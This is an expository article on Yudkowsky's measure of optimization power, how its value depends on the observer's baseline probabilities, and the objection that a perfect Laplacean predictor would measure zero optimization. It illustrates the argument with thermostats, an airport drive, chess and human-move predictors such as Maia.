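# Optimization relative to an observer's knowledge, and the objection from a perfect predictor

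## How can optimization be measured by improbability?

Optimization power is a number meant to measure how strongly a process has pushed the world toward some outcomes and away from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, proposed it in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. Writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, have since refined and challenged it. Someone who shuffles the letters of a book at random will practically never get a play as good as Shakespeare's, so a reader who finds such a play can infer that something other than shuffling produced it. The less likely shuffling was to produce a play at least that good, the greater the optimization power of whatever produced it.

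An optimizer, in this sense, is any process that tends to bring about outcomes high in some ordering, whether or not it has a mind. In *Belief in Intelligence*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky describes a strong chess player as steering the board into the class of winning positions. A thermostat uses a sensor, a heater and a rule connecting them to keep a room near 20 degrees. Natural selection has no explicit target, yet over many generations it produces organisms that survive and reproduce better than their rivals did.

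Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), separates processes that try many candidates and keep the good ones (selection) from processes that get only one attempt and have to steer as they go (control). Natural selection is an example of selection, and a thermostat is an example of control. A chess program does some of both, since it plays one game but searches through many possible continuations before each move.

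*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, says that no formal definition of optimization has won acceptance, and lists awkward cases. One is the bottle cap, which keeps water inside a very small region of space but which hardly anyone would call an optimizer. A measure of how much optimization occurred can be useful before people agree on a definition, much as people used thermometers before they had a theory of heat.

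### Counting outcomes

The measure takes two inputs. The first is a preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. It allows ties, and it records which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. The optimizer doesn't have to contain the ordering. For the thermostat, an engineer can stipulate that temperatures nearer to 20 degrees rank higher. The second input is a way to measure how much of the space of possibilities a given set of outcomes takes up. If the number of possibilities is finite, this can be done by counting the outcomes in the set.

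The amount of optimization, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Each additional bit means that this fraction is half as large. A one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result to about 40.

Take eight equally likely outcomes, ranked without ties:

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Share of all outcomes | Optimization power |
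|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

The phrase "at least as good" is essential because each of the eight outcomes has the same probability, 1/8. The improbability of the exact outcome therefore doesn't depend on how good it is, but the size of the set at or above it does. Even a blind draw from the eight, which has no aim, averages about 1.09 bits, so a small positive score on one occasion is poor evidence of optimization.

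Counting breaks down when the outcomes are infinitely many or when some are likelier than others. Yudkowsky allowed for this by letting a general measure replace the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, uses a probability distribution throughout, which gives the general form:

OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(outcomes at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome achieved and P₀ is the baseline distribution, the probabilities against which x is compared. The formula gives the values in the table above when all outcomes are equally likely, but it can give very different values when they aren't. If the best of the eight outcomes would happen half the time anyway, reaching it counts as 1 bit of optimization instead of 3.

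Bits also add across independent problems. This follows because the chances of independent events multiply. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, published by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, states that the chance of several independent events occurring together is the product of their separate chances. Rolling a one on a single die has probability 1/6, and rolling ones on two dice has probability 1/36. Logarithms turn products into sums, so an optimizer that hits a target of size 1/4 in one problem (2 bits) and a target of size 1/8 in another (3 bits) has hit a target of size 1/32 in the pair (5 bits).

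The sum holds when "at least as good" means at least as good in each problem separately. It can fail when the ordering lets a gain in one problem make up for a loss in the other, for example by adding up the ranks. Take two copies of the eight-outcome problem, with the second-best outcome achieved in both. Six of the 64 combinations are now at least as good, rather than four, because the best outcome in one problem and the third best in the other tie with second best in both. The score therefore falls from 4 bits to about 3.4.

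An action often has several possible results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores such an action by the average of their scores. An even chance of the best and the fourth-best outcome earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as a guaranteed second-best outcome. That may be too high or too low, depending on how much better the best outcome is, which a ranking doesn't show. The same review tried to include utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, but the resulting formulas had problems. One, for instance, gave wildly different answers when a dreadful outcome with zero probability was added. A follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), shows that the desired properties of such a measure can't all hold together. The version that uses only a ranking has remained in use mostly because it is simple, and it is the version discussed from here on.

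### Surprise, entropy and calibration

Optimization power is the surprise, on the baseline distribution, of the event "something at least this good happened". In information theory, the surprise of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, heads carries about 0.014 bits and tails about 6.6.

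Entropy is the expected surprise of a distribution. It is 1 bit per toss for the fair coin and about 0.08 bits for the lopsided coin, because the large surprise is rare. Entropy and surprise are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits, but entropy describes a whole distribution and surprise describes a single event.

Surprise alone is not evidence of optimization. Thirty tosses of a fair coin always produce a string with a probability of about one in a billion, or 30 bits of surprise, and somebody could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that talk of a mind and its preferences shorten the total description of events. The claim about the coin fails this test because stating which string the mind wanted takes as many bits as stating which string came up. A preference such as "nearer to 20 degrees is better" can pass because it is short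 and covers every night of the year.

An observer is calibrated when events given probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) shows that this requires little knowledge. A novice who faces a chess position with 37 legal moves can give each a probability of 1/37. Exactly one of the 37 will occur, so the novice is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about chess. Likewise, someone who gives each side of the lopsided coin a probability of 50 percent is calibrated, because half of the events given that probability occur. A reader objected in the comments that this makes calibration too sensitive to small changes, because "49.9 percent heads, 50.1 percent tails" then counts as terribly calibrated on the same coin.

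Another commenter offered a smoother definition, in which observers are calibrated if their actual surprise matches, on average, the surprise they expected. On the lopsided coin, the 50–50 forecaster expects and gets 1 bit of surprise per toss, and the forecaster who says 99 percent expects and gets 0.08 bits, so both are calibrated. A forecaster who says 80 percent expects 0.72 bits but gets only 0.34, and so is underconfident. The two calibrated forecasters differ in how sharply their probabilities distinguish one outcome from the other, which Yudkowsky calls discrimination. Two observers who know different things can therefore assign very different probabilities to the same toss and both be calibrated.

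### Laplace's demon

Laplace had made that dependence on knowledge central to his account of probability, writing that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. He gives the example of three urns, one filled with black balls and two with white. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from urn C. Although the contents of urn C stay the same, that probability should rise to 1/2 if the person learns that urn A holds white balls, and to 1 if they then learn that urn B does too.

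Laplace's essay takes this to its limit by imagining an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and is vast enough to analyze these data. For such a being "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace saw a faint human likeness of it in astronomers, who had correctly forecast the 1759 return of the comet whose long tail had terrified Europe in 1456.

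The demon can be certain of everything only if the world is deterministic. If chance were real and nothing in the present settled how a coin would fall, an observer with complete information would still have to assign heads a probability of 1/2. Laplace assumes that there is no such chance. He holds that each state of the universe is the effect of the one before and the cause of the one after, and that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's. If he is right, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 reflects some limitation in the person who assigns it.

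An observer may lack either information or the ability to calculate from it. Harré, in *Pierre Simon de Laplace*, writes that Laplace saw ignorance of initial conditions as the only obstacle to complete knowledge of the world. But in Laplace's passage about the demon, the demon must also be able to do the calculation. A person might have a full description of a coin in flight and still be unable to work out in time how it will land. A perfect predictor, then, is an observer who knows the complete state of a deterministic world and its laws, and can compute everything that follows. Determinism alone doesn't make anyone a perfect predictor. Laplace firmly believed in determinism, but he spent the rest of his essay on lotteries, testimony and tables of mortality.

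### Three readings of the baseline

The formula for optimization power contains the probability P₀, but we have not yet specified whose probability it is or under what supposition it is assigned. At least three probabilities could serve as P₀.

Suppose a bedroom thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and on a January morning a thermometer there reads within half a degree of that. The owner, who knows that the heating works, might put the probability of a reading at least this close at 49 in 50. This is the owner's *current belief*, which takes into account everything the owner knows. The owner might put the probability at one in a thousand if the house had no thermostat, which is the *no-optimizer baseline*. Someone else might take a scale from 0 to 40 degrees, give every degree equal weight, and get 1 in 40. This is a *conventional measure*, which doesn't represent anyone's expectations about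 this house or any other.

The owner can accept all three figures without contradiction, because they are answers to different questions. But to apply the formula, we have to choose one of them. This choice is easy to miss in the example of the eight equally likely outcomes. If the outcomes are the faces of a fair eight-sided die, and the observer doesn't suspect that anything might interfere with it, all three readings give 1/8 per face.

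Anyone can compute a conventional measure, but the answer depends on how someone listed the outcomes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a known goal predicts an agent's choices, using a uniform distribution over the available options as its random-chance baseline. Splitting the worst of the eight outcomes into nine variants and counting all sixteen results equally raises the best outcome from 3 bits to 4, although the optimizer has done nothing more. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post made roughly this complaint, that the figure seemed to track the size of the problem space more than anything else.

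*Towards Measures of Optimisation* leans toward the no-optimizer reading. It interprets the default distribution as beliefs about the outcome if the agent doesn't act, or takes some default action. A footnote adds "Or even before we act", which is different because what people believe before they act may already include the expectation that they will act, and act well. In that case, the footnote describes current belief.

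Yudkowsky's own post moves among the readings too. It opens with a conventional measure: count the states, or integrate over a measure on them, and ask how often a random selection from the space would do as well. A few paragraphs later the quantity has become how improbable the event is "in the absence of optimization", or how surprised an observer would be on the hypothesis that no optimization processes were around. That is the no-optimizer baseline, and Yudkowsky chose it for a reason. He wanted the number to serve as evidence, so that a highly optimized outcome would count heavily in favor of an optimizer's being present. (A commenter replied that a small probability under one hypothesis isn't enough for that. If any optimizer worth the name would manage 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits tells *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.)

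The observer's current beliefs become relevant near the end of the post, where Yudkowsky discusses why people fail to be impressed. A solution that a human finds without apparent effort will seem probable to that human, and so won't seem to have taken much optimizing, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. Yudkowsky is describing impressiveness here, which he says is more complicated than optimization power, so it would be unfair to read this as his definition of optimization. But the probability in this case is the observer's own and depends on what the observer can work out.

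How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the kind of optimizer. Demski points out that a selection process has an explicit space of candidates, so its output can be compared with a candidate drawn at random. The problem itself therefore supplies the baseline. A thermostat goes through a given winter only once, so somebody has to construct the other temperatures that might have occurred. Demski calls the resulting judgment very subjective, in part because it is less clear what an unoptimized baseline would be.

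## Why does measured optimization vanish for a perfect predictor?

Of the three readings of the baseline, only the observer's current belief makes measured optimization vanish for a perfect predictor. The better an observer understands an optimizer, the less improbable its successes look, so a perfect predictor such as Laplace's demon finds none of them improbable.

*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a LessWrong post that its author calls random ranting about a confusion, raises this problem. The post treats optimization as "pushing the world into low-probability states" and then questions how improbable an asteroid collision is if astronomers can predict the asteroid's path years ahead. The next example is Elon Musk, whom many readers would call a powerful optimizer, although a strong enough predictor wouldn't have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. The author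 ends up unsure whether optimization exists in the world or only in our model of it.

The post also uses a parable about a storm in Texas to show how knowledge rules out alternatives. An ancient Greek can easily imagine a calm day, since Zeus might have been less angry. A weather expert who saw the storm coming three days earlier can imagine a calm day only by also changing the recent weather in neighboring states. A superintelligence can only answer that there had to be a storm.

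Garrett Baker reached the same conclusion in a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Baker disliked the idea that knowing more about an agent's inner workings should make its outputs less optimized, or that an optimization algorithm stops being one because the people who wrote it know what result it will reach. Another commenter replied that the observer should calculate the surprise assuming no optimizer is present. Baker answered, "But then if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!"

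### The argument in steps

Neither writer set the objection out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. The optimization power of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good.
2. The baseline probabilities are the observer's own, given everything the observer knows.
3. A perfect predictor gives probability 1 to whatever actually happens.
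4. So a perfect predictor measures 0 bits of optimization everywhere (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. How much a process optimizes is a fact about the process, and learning more shouldn't make that fact disappear.
6. So this is not a correct measure of optimization (from 4 and 5).

A perfect predictor assigns probability 1 to the actual outcome. The set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one includes that outcome, so the set also has probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so measured optimization is zero. This holds for any preference ordering and any cause, so a thermostat, an entrepreneur and an asteroid all score zero, whether things turned out well or badly.

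Baker defended premise 5 by imagining someone who asks what an atom is and is told only how to test whether the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. That answer seems to leave out what the atom itself is. The asteroid post expresses less confidence in premise 5 and raises the possibility that optimization might be relative to the observer.

Most of the replies reject premise 2. The commenter who corrected Baker rejected it by having the observer suppose that the optimizer is absent. A later commenter in the same thread also rejected it, and suggested replacing imagined worlds with a controlled experiment in which someone sets up the same messy room twice and puts a tidying robot in it only once. Yudkowsky had in effect rejected the premise too, in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, where the example was a program that plays provably correct checkers from the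 standard starting position. Yudkowsky counted the program as the most powerful optimizer possible for that game and called it "entirely irrelevant" that the program was deterministic or provably correct.

One commenter under the asteroid post made a similar-sounding suggestion, that "low probability" refers to a prior and the collision has probability 1 only once it has happened. This doesn't help, because the demon was certain of the collision at every earlier date too. It does fix a problem of hindsight, since everyone who has seen a result gives it probability 1, so the measure has to use beliefs from before the result came in.

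Another reply is that a perfect predictor does measure zero optimization, but this matters little because a measure of optimization is not a definition of it. Objects have length, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. Similarly, a system can count as optimizing because its state moves up an ordering, whatever its measured optimization. So Baker's conclusion that nothing would be an optimizer doesn't follow, but the measure still has a problem. The commenter who made the comparison added that length is zero where there is no object, whereas the demon's score is zero even when an optimizer is present.

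### Calibrated observers average at most 1.44 bits

The problem arises even for an imperfect predictor, as the bedroom thermostat shows. Its owner knows that the heating works and gives a probability of 49/50 to a reading within half a degree of 20. Such a reading scores only 0.03 bits on the owner's beliefs, but about 10 bits on the no-optimizer baseline, which gives it a probability of one in a thousand.

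If the baseline is current belief, no calibrated observer, including the owner, can expect to measure more than about 1.44 bits, however strong the optimizer is. To prove this, let T be the probability the observer assigned, before the result, to an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. The score is −log₂ T.

For any threshold u between 0 and 1, the outcomes that would make T equal to u or less are those at the top of the ranking, down to some cutoff. The observer's probability that one of these outcomes occurs is the value of T for the lowest-ranked of them, which is at most u. So the observer thinks the chance that T is u or less is at most u. If the observer is calibrated about how good results will be, T is u or less in at most a fraction u of cases.

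In bits, a score of k or more requires T to be 2⁻ᵏ or less, so it happens in at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of cases. A calibrated observer can measure 10 bits or more, but no more than once in 1,024 tries on average. To get the average score, add up the chances of reaching each level:

E[−log₂ T] = ∫₀^∞ Pr(−log₂ T ≥ k) dk ≤ ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ᵏ dk = 1/ln 2 = log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits

The eight equally likely outcomes from earlier satisfy the bound. With u = 0.3, the list contains the best and second-best outcomes, whose combined probability is 0.25. The average score over all eight is 1.09 bits. With a thousand equally likely outcomes, the average rises to 1.436 bits, just short of the limit.

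Suppose machines of different quality aim for the best of the eight outcomes, and an informed observer knows exactly how often each machine produces each outcome. The table compares each machine's average score under a baseline that treats the eight outcomes as equally likely with its average score under the informed observer's beliefs.

| Process | Chance of best outcome | Chance of second best | Average score, equal-chance baseline | Average score, informed observer's beliefs |
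|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draw | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.09 bits | 1.09 bits |
| Fair machine | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Good machine | 9/10 | 1/10 | 2.9 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Flawless machine | 1 | 0 | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The informed observer's scores put the four processes in exactly the wrong order. The blind draw scores highest because its results are the hardest to predict, and the flawless machine scores lowest because its results are certain. This is arguably worse than the demon's scores, which are the same for every process.

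The 1.44-bit figure also appears in statistics. The p-value of a test is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test is true. The S-value, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the p-value, measures the evidence against the hypothesis. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) compares s bits of evidence against a hypothesis to s heads in a row as evidence that a coin favors heads. Greenland and Rafi (2020) point out in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* that even when the hypothesis is true, the S-value of a valid test averages 1.443 bits, which one can regard as noise. When the possible results are discrete, as with the eight outcomes, the average is at most 1.443 bits.

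Optimization power has the same form as a p-value, with "at least as good" in place of "at least as extreme", so it measures evidence against the baseline. If the baseline is what the observer believes, and the observer is right, the baseline has no error to detect and the score reflects only noise.

Noise can, however, add up over repeated trials. Greenland and Rafi note that S-values summed over K independent studies of a true hypothesis average K times the single-study figure. Likewise, a hundred blind draws from the eight outcomes total about 109 bits. A hundred successes by the flawless machine still total zero bits for an observer who knows the machine, so a long record of success does not get around the bound.

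Denying determinism doesn't answer the objection either. If some events are truly random, premise 3 is false, but a demon who knows all the chances is still a calibrated observer, so its average score can't exceed 1.44 bits.

### Could a perfect predictor exist?

One can also deny premise 3 by saying that no such predictor is possible. In practice, a predictor inside the universe would need to store a description of a universe that includes the predictor, and in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even the smallest error in that description soon grows large. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves a different kind of limit, which holds whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power the predictor has.

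Wolpert starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is anything in the universe with a setup (how someone has configured it and which question it is to answer) and a yes-or-no conclusion. A device can *infer* a quantity, such as a bedroom's temperature at seven tomorrow morning, if for every possible value there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Will it be this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history in which the device has that setup. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

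The theorem states that for every device there is some yes-or-no question that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. Suppose a computer displays yes or no at noon, in a deterministic world whose laws never turn two different states into the same one. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the display reads yes at noon. The computer's question is whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If it displays yes, the universe will be in H, so the answer is wrong. If it displays no, the universe will be outside H, so the answer is also wrong. Programming the correct answer into the computer in advance doesn't help, because the display would still have to show it.

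A further theorem shows that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. So at most one of two independent demons could foresee everything the other will conclude.

This rules out an infallible, general-purpose predictor inside the universe it predicts. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found that fairly obvious and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. The theorem doesn't touch a demon that looks on from outside. Nor does it say much about particular questions. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, *some* device infers it, and remarks that the limits often don't matter in practice, since people usually want to predict certain things rather than everything. (A device here is just a pair of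 mathematical functions, so the result doesn't promise that anybody could build it.)

The objection to optimization power needs only one observer who foresees one success. Wolpert's theorem doesn't stop an observer from foreseeing that a thermostat will keep a room near 20 degrees. The theorem limits prediction more when the optimizer reads the forecast and acts on it. Suppose a player wins a coin-guessing game by choosing heads whenever the forecast is tails, and tails whenever it is heads. Nobody can show that player a correct forecast of the choice. But anyone can forecast the win, which is what the measure scores, and can even announce that forecast, since the player has no wish to prove it wrong.

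### The trend as knowledge grows

So the impossibility reply may be true and still not answer the objection, if the objection depends only on what happens as observers approach the demon's knowledge. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made this argument using the tidying robot. As observers learn more, the worlds they can't rule out become more like the actual one, in which the robot tidies the room, so the measured optimization shrinks. It is strange for a measure of the robot to shrink as observers learn more, even when their knowledge is far from perfect.

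On the current-belief reading, the average score does tend to fall as the observer learns more. In the earlier example of eight equally likely outcomes, the average is 1.09 bits. It falls to 0.85 bits if the observer first learns whether the result is in the top or bottom half of the ranking, to 0.5 bits if the observer learns which pair of neighboring outcomes contains it, and to 0 if the observer learns the outcome itself. For any finite ranking, more information can lower the expected score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, when averaged over everything the observer might learn. This is because the expected score is a concave function of the observer's probabilities.

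A single piece of news can raise a score. If the thermostat's owner hears that the boiler has been failing and lowers the probability of a reading near 20 from 49/50 to 1/10, that reading scores 3.3 bits instead of 0.03. The average score can also drop suddenly as the observer's forecast improves. When outcomes vary continuously and no two of them tie, the average is 1.44 bits whether the forecast covers a range of 10 degrees or a thousandth of a degree, and it drops to 0 only when the observer becomes certain. Real thermometers round their readings, so in practice the average starts to drop once the forecast range is about as narrow as the rounding.

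Neither complication helps the measure much, since in both cases the number follows the observer's state of mind and says little about the heater. The appeal to the trend therefore does save the objection from Wolpert. It doesn't save premise 2, which it depends on as much as the original argument did. With a baseline that stays fixed, another commenter pointed out, learning more about the actual world may widen the gap as easily as narrow it. (Whether a perfect predictor could form such a baseline is a further question.)

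### A foreseen optimizer still has to act

Some readers of *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* thought it had overlooked something simple. One wrote that a powerful predictor can anticipate what an optimizer will bring about, but the optimizer still has to bring it about. This is plainly right about causes. The thermostat's owner may be sure that the room will be warm tomorrow, but the heating still has to run to warm it.

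But being right about causes doesn't change the score. The formula depends only on a probability, so if that probability is 1, the result is 0 bits no matter how much work the optimizer did. The reply relies on the word "pushing" in the post's phrase, rather than on "low-probability states". The author anticipated this and warned that such a definition moves all the confusion into the word "pushing".

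The number can reflect the work only if someone specifies what would have happened without it. The same commenter did this by comparing the world with one in which the optimizer doesn't exist, and said that the optimizer's existence shifts probabilities toward the states it optimizes for. This is the no-optimizer baseline again, so the reply is a good reason to reject premise 2 but not a separate answer to the objection, and it has whatever difficulties that baseline has.

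It also counts too many things as optimizers. Another commenter accepted that the asteroid optimizes, because there would have been no collision without it. By that reasoning, any cause optimizes, given an ordering that ranks its effect highly. One question in the post is whether the Bible optimizes the world or its authors deserve the credit, and a commenter replied that credit needn't add up to 100 percent. In a chain of ten links, each link is fully responsible for the chain holding, so the total is 1,000 percent. This is a sensible view of responsibility but an awkward way to measure optimization, because a link that merely passes the force along gets as much credit as one that steers.

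The asteroid and the entrepreneur do differ in how they respond to disturbances, though comparing each with its absence doesn't show this. A small push early enough would make the asteroid miss, and nothing about the asteroid would bring it back on course, but an entrepreneur who loses a supplier looks for another. Someone who knows the entrepreneur well may be confident that the company will get its parts without knowing who will sell them.

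## How can one predict what an optimizer will achieve but not what it will do?

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* treats this as a puzzle and illustrates it with a traveler in an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives them to the airport. At each intersection, the traveler can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. But the traveler was sure before getting into the car that they would reach the airport, and would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and had to make completely different turns.

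Most shortcuts for predicting an outcome also predict the steps along the way. Suppose a coin lies heads up on a table and someone turns it over every minute. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn, because a hundred is even, and the same rule gives the face at any minute in between. The traveler, however, can predict where the journey will end without predicting any of the turns or even knowing where it starts. The traveler does need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city, but they can know all this without knowing any of the streets.

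Yudkowsky's other case is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move on the board, so the guess will be the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the forecast of any single move, but it does put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. There are an enormous number of such positions, but a draw or a loss would still count against the belief.

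In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky turns this into a criterion for when talk of optimization is worthwhile. It beats a mechanical explanation when disturbances to a system defeat our ability to predict its intermediate steps but not our ability to predict a *narrow* final outcome. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" does. Yudkowsky stresses that the criterion depends on what the observer can predict. A powerful enough mind could model a human brain as moving parts and have no use for the idea of a goal, like the Martians whom the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined predicting people from physics alone. (Abram Demski's name for agency as a less powerful observer sees it is Vingean agency.)

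### Why the result is steadier than the actions

A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* found this unsurprising, because every control system behaves the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter explained that the actions cause the result but are also selected to produce it. Anyone who knows that a mechanism is selecting them this way can predict the result without predicting the actions.

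Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside. To hold the room at 20 degrees, the heating must supply 2 kilowatts when it is 10 degrees outside and 6 kilowatts when it is 10 below zero. An owner who considers every outside temperature in that range equally likely has no idea where between 2 and 6 kilowatts the heating will run. But the uncertainty about the heating and the uncertainty about the weather cancel, so the owner can be nearly certain of the room's temperature.

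They cancel only because the heating matches the weather. If the heater supplied 6 kilowatts on a 10-degree day, the room would reach 40 degrees, and if it supplied 2 kilowatts on the coldest day, the room would settle at 0. If each day's heating were paired with the weather of another day picked at random, the heating and the weather would each vary exactly as much as before, but the room would be within half a degree of 20 only about 5 percent of the time.

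The commenter added that we can detect a control system inside a black box because the result stays constant while the actions vary. The commenter also noted that astronomers, too, can calculate where an asteroid will be without calculating the rest of its path. But their formulas would give any earlier position just as well, so the asteroid is more like the coin on the table than like the drive.

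### The airport drive in numbers

Suppose the drive passes through ten intersections and the friend can go three ways at each. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Suppose 29 of them reach the airport in time. The passenger has no map, and knows how many routes work but not which. To the passenger, the friend seems equally likely to take any of the 59,049 routes, yet the passenger is 99 percent sure of arriving in time. These beliefs are consistent because the passenger trusts the friend to know which routes work.

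To see how much of this confidence depends on that trust, keep the passenger's beliefs about the turns and the passenger's beliefs about the city, but treat them as unrelated. Every route is still equally likely, and 29 of them still work, so the probability of arriving in time is 29/59,049, or about 1 in 2,036. This is the independence baseline. The gap between it and the passenger's actual belief is

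log₂ (0.99 ÷ 29/59,049) ≈ 11 bits

The 5 percent figure for the mismatched heating was also an independence baseline. It is much higher than the one in a thousand that the thermostat's owner expected without a thermostat, because a badly timed heater still heats the room.

Suppose the passenger now has a map with the 29 good routes marked on it. The passenger is still 99 percent sure of arriving, so each of the 29 routes gets a probability of about 3.4 percent, and the other routes share the remaining 1 percent. Treating the turns and the city as unrelated no longer makes a difference, because only one city is possible. The probability that the friend takes one of the 29 routes is 99 percent either way, so the gap is 0. The passenger still doesn't know which of the 29 the friend will take, and the uncertainty about the route is about 5 bits of entropy.

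| Observer | Belief in arriving | Independence baseline | Gap | Doubt about the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger without a map | 99% | 0.05% | 11 bits | 15.8 bits |
| Passenger who knows only that every good route starts with a left turn | 99% | 0.15% | 9.4 bits | 14.3 bits |
| Passenger with the map | 99% | 99% | 0 bits | 5.0 bits |
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

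The map removes 10.8 bits of uncertainty about the route. This equals the average gap for the passenger without a map, including the 1 percent of drives that arrive late, for which the gap is −6.6 bits. The two figures are always equal. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the route and the city, which is the amount that learning one would reveal about the other.

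A calibrated observer can therefore expect a large gap, even though their score against current belief can't average more than 1.44 bits. So a passenger who is already confident of the friend's skill can still measure it against the independence baseline. But the gap disappears long before the passenger becomes a perfect predictor. For the passenger with the map, knowing the goal and the circumstances was enough to remove it, even though that passenger knows nothing about the friend's brain and can't say which route the car will take.

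A gap of zero doesn't by itself show that the observer expects success. A passenger who had the map but no idea where the friend was heading would give arrival a probability of 29/59,049 on both calculations. (A measure that counted all routes equally, whatever anyone believed, would still credit the friend with 11 bits after the passenger saw the map.)

### An opponent who plays moves from a forecast

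One can build the independence baseline as well as calculate it. The passenger without a map gives each turn a probability of one third, so a driver who rolled a die at every intersection would fit that forecast perfectly. That driver would reach the airport in time about once in 2,036 drives.

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* describes a chess opponent of this kind. In each position, a weaker player writes down a probability for every move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities and plays it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work about AI alignment, replaces Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat him, and calls the random player RandomBlue.

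In any position, the weaker player has the same beliefs about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue. Arbital explains the difference by considering a move that the weaker player thought unlikely. If Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue has presumably calculated that it is better than every alternative, including the move the weaker player expected, so the game will probably end sooner and worse for the weaker player. If RandomBlue plays it, the move was drawn at random, and the weaker player had good reason to rate it poorly.

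Small probabilities of a bad move add up over a game. If the forecast gives blunders a total probability of 2 percent in each position, RandomBlue has about a 55 percent chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that if Kasparov never plays dreadful moves, a good forecast would give them practically no probability, so the computer wouldn't play them either. That is right for a forecaster who can recognize dreadful moves, but one who can't tell a blunder from a brilliant sacrifice has to give some probability to both. Another reader suspected that sampling moves one at a time would spoil any longer plan, but a third replied that most chess programs keep no plan from one move to the next and still play well.

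The passenger lacked a map, but the weaker chess player can see everything relevant on the board and lacks only the ability to calculate where each move leads. With unlimited computing power, the player's forecast would favor moves that really are good, and an opponent drawing moves from that forecast would play well too. A gap can therefore come from missing information or from missing calculation.

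Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses the same reasoning to argue that no person can consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions, since a person who could would be just as intelligent. The argument applies to exact actions, so it doesn't rule out predicting results. It also doesn't show that unpredictability is a sign of skill. Yudkowsky notes that a program can surprise people who are more competent than it is if it searches among options they rarely consider. And in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, however clever the opponent.

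### Programs that forecast human moves

Researchers can try something close to this experiment with programs that predict human chess moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that learn from human games to predict the moves of players at a given level. The project began from the finding that existing chess engines are poorly suited to this task, even at reduced strength, so being far better than a person at chess is evidently not enough to predict that person's moves.

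*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared Maia with its successors on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The test left out openings, which are easy to memorize, and moves players rushed because they were almost out of time.

| Program | Year | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
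| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

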